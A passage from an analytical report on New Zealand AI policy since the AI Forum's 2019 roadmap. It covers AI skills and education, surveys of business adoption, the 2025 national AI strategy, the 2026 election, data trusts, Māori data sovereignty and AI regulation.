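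The AI Forum wanted schools to increase the supply of talent over time, but its main worry was a shortage of qualified teachers. The Principals' Federation had estimated that only 4,000 of the country's 100,000 teachers could teach the technology curriculum, and the AI Forum inferred that even fewer could introduce AI. This shortage is less worrying for secondary schools, where one specialist can teach technology to many classes, than for primary schools, where one teacher usually covers most subjects.

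A new digital technologies curriculum was due in every school by 2020, and the government had committed $40 million to training teachers for it. The curriculum mentioned AI by name only once, as one of several examples for the final year of school. The AI Forum wanted little more than this. It thought pupils needed mathematics, coding and a general idea of what AI is, since detailed lessons would soon be out of date. This was good advice, because AI in 2026 is very different from AI in 2019.

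The government's latest change to senior schooling is broader than AI. *New Zealand unveils nine industry-led school subjects* (Mitchell, 2026) describes courses for the last two years of school that will link lessons more closely to jobs and training. They will count towards school qualifications as English and maths do. Students can take them from 2029, so the first to finish will enter the workforce more than ten years after the roadmap.

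Universities already had plenty of courses, with the AI Forum counting about 23 undergraduate and 40 postgraduate ones. It concluded that the difficulty was attracting students, especially women, who made up less than a fifth of computer science enrolments. Victoria University of Wellington has since opened a centre for data science and AI, which a minister launched in June 2023. Its aquaculture programme also offers scholarships to young Māori, but by 2024 it had offered undergraduate ones to only three students in four years, too few to do much about the gap that the employers described.

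The roadmap's model for teaching adults was Finland, which had set out to teach the basics of AI to 1 percent of its people through a free online course called *Elements of AI*. Finland also offered the course to prisoners. The same share of New Zealanders would have been about 49,000 people. The AI Forum wanted New Zealand to quickly create its own free materials. But the Finnish course was already free worldwide, so publicising it and adding some local examples might have achieved most of the benefit at much lower cost.

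The data science programmes have run some training for specialists. Waikato taught machine learning to flood experts from its regional council in June 2023, and Auckland helped run a 2024 event where more than 1,000 researchers learned data skills. A Finnish-style course would have to reach about fifty times as many people, most of whom are not researchers.

### How many businesses use AI?

The roadmap's adoption figures come from the market research firm IDC. In IDC's 2018 survey, 1.2 percent of New Zealand organisations had adopted AI. Another 17.3 percent planned to adopt it within two years and 44.4 percent in two to five years, while 37 percent were exploring it without any plans.

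The roadmap gives no sample size beside these numbers, but they fit a survey of 81 organisations exactly, with 1, 14, 36 and 30 in the four groups. A sample of 162 with two adopters would also fit. If the sample was 81, the 1.2 percent was a single organisation, and one more would have doubled the reported national adoption rate. The 44.4 percent is more reliable, since it would represent at least 36 organisations, but it measures only what managers told a market researcher they would buy within five years, which did not commit them to anything.

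Another IDC survey from the same year found much higher adoption. The AI Forum attributed the difference to confusion about "what is and isn't AI", which is probably correct. A bank that uses software to flag suspicious payments might answer yes or no depending on how the question describes AI. In a third survey, by the accounting firm PwC, no chief executives said they used AI widely, although 84 percent expected it to change their business within five years. The surveys consistently show that very few New Zealand businesses relied heavily on AI in 2018 and 2019.

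The AI Forum later started its own regular survey because, it said at the launch, there was "no equivalent data being collected in New Zealand". Its partners were Victoria University of Wellington and Callaghan Innovation, a government agency. Amazon Web Services, which sells AI services, sponsored the first report, *New Zealand's AI Productivity Report* (2024).

AI Forum New Zealand's March 2025 follow-up, *AI in Action*, says that 96 percent of New Zealand workers "report increased efficiency due to AI". An earlier round found that 93 percent of businesses saw AI improving their workers' productivity. Neither figure can be compared with IDC's 1.2 percent to measure growth in adoption, because IDC asked whether an organisation had adopted AI systems, while the newer figures are about whether AI helps. The 96 percent must describe workers who already use AI, not the whole workforce, since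 someone who never uses AI can't report that it has made them faster.

The technology also changed between the surveys. In 2018, a company that wanted AI usually had to buy or build a system, and its managers would have known about it. Since ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, an employee can use AI in a browser without telling anyone. A firm where half the staff do this might reasonably say that it has adopted AI or that it hasn't. Measuring the change since 2018 properly would require asking a random sample of firms the same question in both periods, with the same definition of AI.

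Neither of the AI Forum's figures measures how much more a business produces. An employee who saves an hour a week may feel more efficient while the firm's output stays the same. AI Forum New Zealand's *New Zealand's AI Productivity Report* (August 2025) is more cautious than readers might expect from the 96 percent figure, and its foreword says the country is "still at the early stages" of adoption.

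The AI Forum's largest claim about the economy, made in its 2018 report, was that AI could be worth between $22.5 billion and $53.6 billion a year by 2035. That was about 8 to 18 percent of New Zealand's economy, which produced a little under $300 billion a year at the time. The estimate is hard to disprove because the range is so wide and 2035 is still nine years away, and surveys of how workers feel about AI can't confirm it.

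The government is piloting $15,000 AI grants for small businesses, and interest.co.nz's *Small business AI grants scheme extended to mid-2027* reports a six-month extension. The 2018 report recommended support for small and medium firms, but governments subsidise small businesses so often that the similarity is little evidence of the report's influence.

### AI in the industry plans

The roadmap also recommended that the government include AI in every Industry Development Plan. On 30 October 2019, the AI Forum published a report on AI in agriculture, one of the industries chosen for a plan, but much of the report's message was again that the country needed to work on the foundations.

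The government called the finished documents Industry Transformation Plans. The plans depended on the support of the ministers who had commissioned them, and the new government that took office in November 2023 ended the programme. Businesses therefore had only a few years to act on anything the plans said about AI.

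## National strategy, data sharing and ethics since 2019

The industry plans were one way for the AI Forum to get AI into policy without a national AI strategy. New Zealand published a strategy in July 2025, almost six years after the roadmap. It requires much less of the government than the AI Forum had recommended, and it leaves out the roadmap's main proposal on data.

### The argument over waiting

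By September 2019, more than twenty countries had some form of AI strategy, starting with Canada in March 2017. The AI Forum counted ten more governments that intended to present one within a year. New Zealand's government was among the ten, but it was unclear whether anyone there was working on one.

The AI Forum argued for starting anyway because existing goals could guide the investment and delay would be expensive. Its evidence on the cost of delay came from economic models. A McKinsey chart in the roadmap shows cash flow rising 122 percent by 2030 for organisations that adopt AI early and falling 23 percent for those that lag behind. McKinsey described these as simulated figures that indicate a direction, not forecasts. They also describe competing organisations, which may lose customers to rivals if they adopt AI late. Countries are in a different position because they can adopt late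 and buy tools that others have paid to develop.

It was also unclear what New Zealand was missing, because AI strategies elsewhere varied in scope and funding. The analyst Tim Dutton compared 18 national and regional strategies across eight policy areas, such as research, ethics and data. Only five covered all eight areas, and seven covered four or fewer. Some governments funded their plans heavily. Britain's included over NZ$800 million for data science and AI research, and an unfunded strategy would have given New Zealand much less.

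The roadmap's list of risks contains a good argument for planning first. The AI Forum warned that without a coordinated workforce policy, "a few hungry sectors" could take all the AI talent and leave the universities short. Its own flagship projects could have caused this problem, because health, transport and conservation agencies would have been bidding for the same few senior people if they had all started building national models at once. A strategy could have set the order in which the projects began. The AI Forum's chair promised to keep working towards "a cohesive national AI strategy".

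Since the strategy took so long, starting without one was probably the better advice, though somebody still had to choose between projects.

### From 2019 to the 2025 strategy

The government wrote strategies on related subjects first. It published a data strategy in December 2018, and officials were working on a digital government strategy when the roadmap came out. A broader Digital Strategy for Aotearoa followed in 2022.

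In June 2024, Cabinet agreed a "strategic approach" to AI. Ministers wanted more use of AI, adopted the OECD's AI principles as a key direction and preferred existing laws and guidance to a separate AI law. A year later Shane Reti, the minister for science, innovation and technology, asked his colleagues to approve a full strategy. His Cabinet paper, MBIE's *Going for Growth* (2025), calls it New Zealand's first AI strategy and says that every other OECD country had one.

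Reti's reasons were partly about how New Zealand looked abroad. The country ranked 40th of 188 on an index of government AI readiness by Oxford Insights, a consultancy, and 35th of 36 on one from Stanford University. He pointed out that having a strategy is a criterion in many such indices, and wrote that a public position mattered "for the purposes of overseas rankings" and for attracting foreign capital. In 2019, the AI Forum had reported that New Zealand ranked 13th on the Oxford Insights index, and that the consultancy thought staying near the top depended partly on producing a strategy. The fall to 40th fits that warning, although changes in the index or progress elsewhere could also explain it.

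In the Cabinet paper, Reti wrote that separate guidance for businesses would be "as practically important as the strategy is symbolically important".

### What the strategy does

MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence: Investing with Confidence* (2025) is mainly about getting businesses to use AI. Building large general models often costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the government wants New Zealanders to become "sophisticated adopters" of models built elsewhere. The AI Forum had also wanted New Zealand to apply AI to practical problems, but with the government doing much more of the work.

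| | 2019 roadmap | 2025 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Wellbeing, environmental and economic goals | Business productivity and economic growth |
| Who leads | Partnerships of government, business, universities and iwi | Businesses, while the government removes barriers |
| New money | "Relatively modest" investments, with no sum | None attached |
| Projects | A few national flagship projects | Examples of what companies already do |
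| Data sharing | Trials of data trusts | No equivalent proposal |
| Law | Review existing laws, with some new law possible | Existing laws, amended where necessary, and no separate AI law |

The strategy mentions some large sums, but they come from existing or separate budgets. For example, it lists $213 million for tuition and training subsidies, which cover much more than AI. It also reports that businesses have spent an estimated $611 million since 2019 on AI-related projects approved for a research tax credit. The credit has no particular focus on AI. At its rate of 15 percent, public support for these projects would be up to about $92 million.

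Some of the listed actions are thin. For example, many businesses don't understand what AI could do for them, and the government's action to address this barrier is to publish the strategy. The main economic claim also deserves caution. The Cabinet paper states that generative AI could add "up to" $75 billion to the economy by 2038, while the strategy gives the figure as $76 billion and omits "up to". Both figures come from research by Microsoft, which sells generative AI.

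Officials showed a draft strategy to universities, research institutes and industry groups in April 2025. MBIE reports that those consulted broadly agreed the country needed a strategy, but many wanted more direct intervention, including investment in national capabilities and infrastructure. Reti answered that businesses are best placed to decide how to use AI. That reasoning works well for office software, where a firm pays for the tool and gets the benefit, but poorly for the roadmap's national models of cancer risk or road crashes, because public agencies hold most of the data and no single business would gain enough to justify building the models.

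The Cabinet paper names the AI Forum as one of the groups consulted and describes its response as positive on balance. In the strategy, MBIE describes the Forum as an association of over 230 organisations. Neither document mentions the roadmap or the 2018 report. The strategy follows the same five OECD recommendations as the roadmap's policy map, but New Zealand had signed up to the OECD principles, so the shared structure doesn't show that officials used the map. MBIE had helped to pay for the roadmap, so officials there presumably knew about it.

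### The AI Forum's own plans

Meanwhile, AI Forum of New Zealand's *AI Blueprint For Aotearoa Launched* announced the first of the forum's own new plans in July 2024. The blueprint lists six sectors for investment: agriculture, construction and engineering, the creative industries, education, the environment and health. Transport, one of the roadmap's three example fields, is not among them. The blueprint sets out activities for the following 12 months and five-year goals for each sector, which makes it easier to check than the roadmap.

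The AI Forum's relationship with the government had also changed. In 2018 it asked for a national strategy, but its *AI Blueprint for Aotearoa New Zealand* describes a plan meant to align with principles and a roadmap that the government was already writing.

A new version, the AI Forum of New Zealand's *AI Blueprint for Aotearoa* (2026), came out in May 2026. It adds work on sustainability and on social licence, meaning public acceptance of AI. The social licence work includes measuring a baseline for trust, so the AI Forum could later check whether trust had risen. The Blueprint has no such measure for its larger aim, for New Zealand to be "a global leader" in responsible AI by 2030. That aim also fits poorly with a government strategy based on adopting what other countries build.

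### The 2026 election

The 2025 strategy promises businesses stable policy, but the next government may want to change it. In September 2026 Labour, the main opposition party, proposed an Office of AI to coordinate work across government, with a senior minister accountable for it. New Zealand Labour Party's *Election 2026* (2026) criticises the "light-touch" approach for leaving too many decisions to large technology companies. RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) reports that the party also promised an online safety regulator and rules to ensure creators are paid for their work. An Office of AI would provide some of the coordination that the AI Forum wanted in 2019, though Labour's statement doesn't mention the AI Forum. News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026) reports that other parties disagreed about whether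 the country needs such an office.

The governing coalition won 65 of the 130 seats in the election on 7 November, one short of a majority (News.at, *Rechte Regierung verliert Mehrheit in Neuseeland*, 2026). Christopher Luxon became caretaker prime minister and needed the support of the small Opportunity Party to stay in office (Xinhua, *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock*, 2026). The parties were still talking on 1 December (Chapman, *Untangling the spider’s web of coalition negotiations*, 2026).

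### How a data trust would work

The roadmap's most specific proposal on data was to try out data trusts in agriculture, tourism and health. The AI Forum thought trusts could fix problems such as the imbalance between farmers and the agricultural technology firms that supply their sensors and software. Each firm collects records from many farms and can compare them, while a farmer sees only one farm's data. The firm may therefore gain far more from the data than the farmers who produced it.

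In a data trust, farmers and firms would first agree on a purpose, such as predicting crop disease, and then give control of the data to independent trustees. A university or company that wanted to use the data would apply to the trustees, who would decide whether the request fitted the purpose and what conditions to set. The trustees would also be responsible for keeping the data accurate and secure.

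New Zealand law makes it hard to set up a data trust. An ordinary trust holds property, but the roadmap notes that New Zealand law doesn't recognise ownership of data as such. People can agree by contract who "owns" a dataset, but the contract generally binds only those who signed it. If someone else got a copy, the trustees might have little power to stop them using it. A New Zealand data trust would probably need to be a set of contracts, perhaps combined with a company, and the AI Forum pointed to British legal work on both arrangements.

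Persuading organisations to join could be harder still. The AI Forum acknowledged that competitors would have to contribute, but the firm with the most data has the least reason to share it. Health looks more promising because public bodies hold many of the records, and the diagram for the roadmap's breast cancer example includes a data trust. But sharing data for a vague purpose would also do the most harm in health. A 2017 inquiry found against the Ministry of Social Development for seeking people's data for possible future uses that it had not made clear.

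The AI Forum reported that the economic evidence for data trusts was weak. The consultancy London Economics had assessed them for the Open Data Institute, a British organisation that promotes data sharing. It reached no strong conclusions about their benefits and thought data trusts should demonstrate some benefits before governments supported them. The AI Forum replied that governments might support them "regardless of the economics", because they would help productivity and innovation. But higher productivity is an economic benefit, and nobody had yet shown that data trusts produced it. Small pilots were still a reasonable way to test this, if someone had decided beforehand what would count as success.

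Neither the 2025 strategy nor its Cabinet paper mentions a data trust in any of the three sectors. New Zealand already had other ways to share data, which may have weakened the case for a new one. Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, links records from across government in a research database. Researchers describe their aims and methods when they apply for access, much as they would to a data trust, and then work in a secure data lab. For tourism, a commercial arm of Stats NZ combined anonymised phone data from several companies to show how people move around the country. A government agency makes the decisions in both cases, whereas independent trustees would make them in a data trust.

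### Māori data sovereignty

Control over data is especially important to Māori. The AI Forum defined Māori data as data that Māori produce, and data about Māori or the environments they have relationships with. This could include river readings as well as patient records. According to the roadmap, such data is a living taonga, or treasure, and Māori have traditionally looked after data collectively.

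Ordinary consent forms don't fit this well because each records only one person's consent. A woman who lets researchers sequence her genome for a cancer model also reveals something about her relatives. If the model uses data from thousands of Māori women, it could support conclusions about a whole iwi that never agreed to take part.

A data trust could give iwi seats among the trustees and a say over each use of the data. The AI Forum wanted Māori to take part in decisions about Māori data, but in its account of data trusts it didn't specify who would appoint the trustees or whether any would be Māori. Without Māori trustees, a trust could just move control from a ministry to another group of outsiders.

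When the roadmap came out, Stats NZ was already designing an approach to data governance with Māori representatives. In 2023 Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori organisation that works on data for iwi, published a Māori Data Governance Model for the public service. MBIE's strategy acknowledges the risk that companies will train AI on cultural knowledge without consent. It reports two responses, neither of which gives an iwi the power to refuse: Te Puni Kōkiri, the ministry for Māori development, is "exploring ways" to prevent commercial misuse, and a government centre has published guidance on using Māori data.

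Some Māori organisations have more control because they do the technical work themselves. Te Hiku Media, whose speech recognition work the government helped to fund, runs its own transcription service. According to the strategy, its model transcribes te reo Māori with 92 percent accuracy. But most iwi don't have their own engineers and servers, so they still depend on the rules that others follow.

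### Existing laws and their gaps

"Towards Our Intelligent Future" generally held that many existing laws already applied to AI but that New Zealand might need some new ones. The AI Forum and its lawyers were right that existing laws applied. A bank that unlawfully discriminates against loan applicants is still liable under the Human Rights Act 1993 if it used software to make the decisions, and public agencies also have duties under the Bill of Rights Act 1990.

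"Towards Our Intelligent Future" identified specific gaps in the law. Copyright law recognised computer-generated works, but it was unclear who would own something that an AI system made from a customer's data. Pricing software might also raise prices without any agreement between sellers, if two shops' programs each learned that undercutting the other was pointless. The AI Forum suggested that the law might have to ban this. It also thought that people affected by AI-based decisions should have a right to ask for an explanation, and that the government might appoint an AI ombudsperson.

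The chapter is less reliable on safety. It attributes the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft to a "malfunctioning AI flight system", but the system was conventional software that followed fixed rules and acted on readings from a faulty sensor. The crashes are a good argument for testing automated systems thoroughly, but they provide little evidence about AI.

Privacy law was the obvious place for changes because Parliament was already considering a privacy bill. The Privacy Commissioner wanted the bill to address algorithmic transparency and allow fines of up to $1 million. The AI Forum correctly thought the change on algorithms was unlikely. The Privacy Act 2020 requires organisations to report serious breaches, but it contains no general right to object to automated decisions, and the maximum fine for its offences is $10,000.

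### Principles, the Algorithm Charter and official guidance

Most of what New Zealand has added since 2019 is voluntary.

| | Who it covers | Does it bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| *Trustworthy AI in Aotearoa* (2020) | Anyone who builds or uses AI | No |
| Algorithm Charter (2020) | Government agencies that signed it | A public commitment, with no penalties |
| Privacy Act 2020 | Organisations that handle personal information | Yes |
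| Public service AI framework and guidance (2025) | Government agencies | Guidance, not law |
| *Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses* (2025) | Businesses | No |

The AI Forum's principles, *Trustworthy AI in Aotearoa*, cover fairness, reliability, transparency, human oversight and wellbeing. Six months before publishing them, the Forum had written in the roadmap that self-regulation "does not always work", citing Google's ethics board, which collapsed within a week. The Forum's principles also rely on self-regulation. The Forum can't make laws, but it could have made compliance a condition of membership.

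Agencies that sign the government's Algorithm Charter promise to explain how algorithms inform their decisions, check those algorithms for bias, keep people involved and include a te ao Māori perspective. The last promise closely resembles the roadmap's proposal that any ethical guidelines include a Māori worldview. But the charter grew out of the government's own 2018 review of algorithms in 14 agencies, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the roadmap influenced it. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the charter after its first year and found that agencies widely supported it but wanted more help applying it.

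The roadmap describes a stricter alternative, the Canadian government's directive on automated decisions. The directive came with an impact assessment that determines how much human involvement, outside review and monitoring a system needs. New Zealand's charter leaves more of that judgement to each agency.

The 2025 guidance for businesses covers subjects such as cybersecurity, privacy and intellectual property. The government hopes that clearer guidance will make firms less nervous about using AI. It may well help managers work out which laws apply, but it can't reassure customers who think those laws are too weak.

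In a comment that MBIE included in the Cabinet paper, the Privacy Commissioner cited a survey of 47 countries in which New Zealand had the smallest share of people who strongly accepted AI. About 80 percent of New Zealanders did not think current regulation was adequate. The Commissioner agreed with ministers that New Zealand didn't yet need a specific AI law, but pointed to "known regulatory gaps" and had seen no analysis of where existing rules worked and where they fell short. The AI Forum had called for that kind of review in 2018 and again in the roadmap. The Commissioner suggested updating the Privacy Act first, which was then less than five years old.
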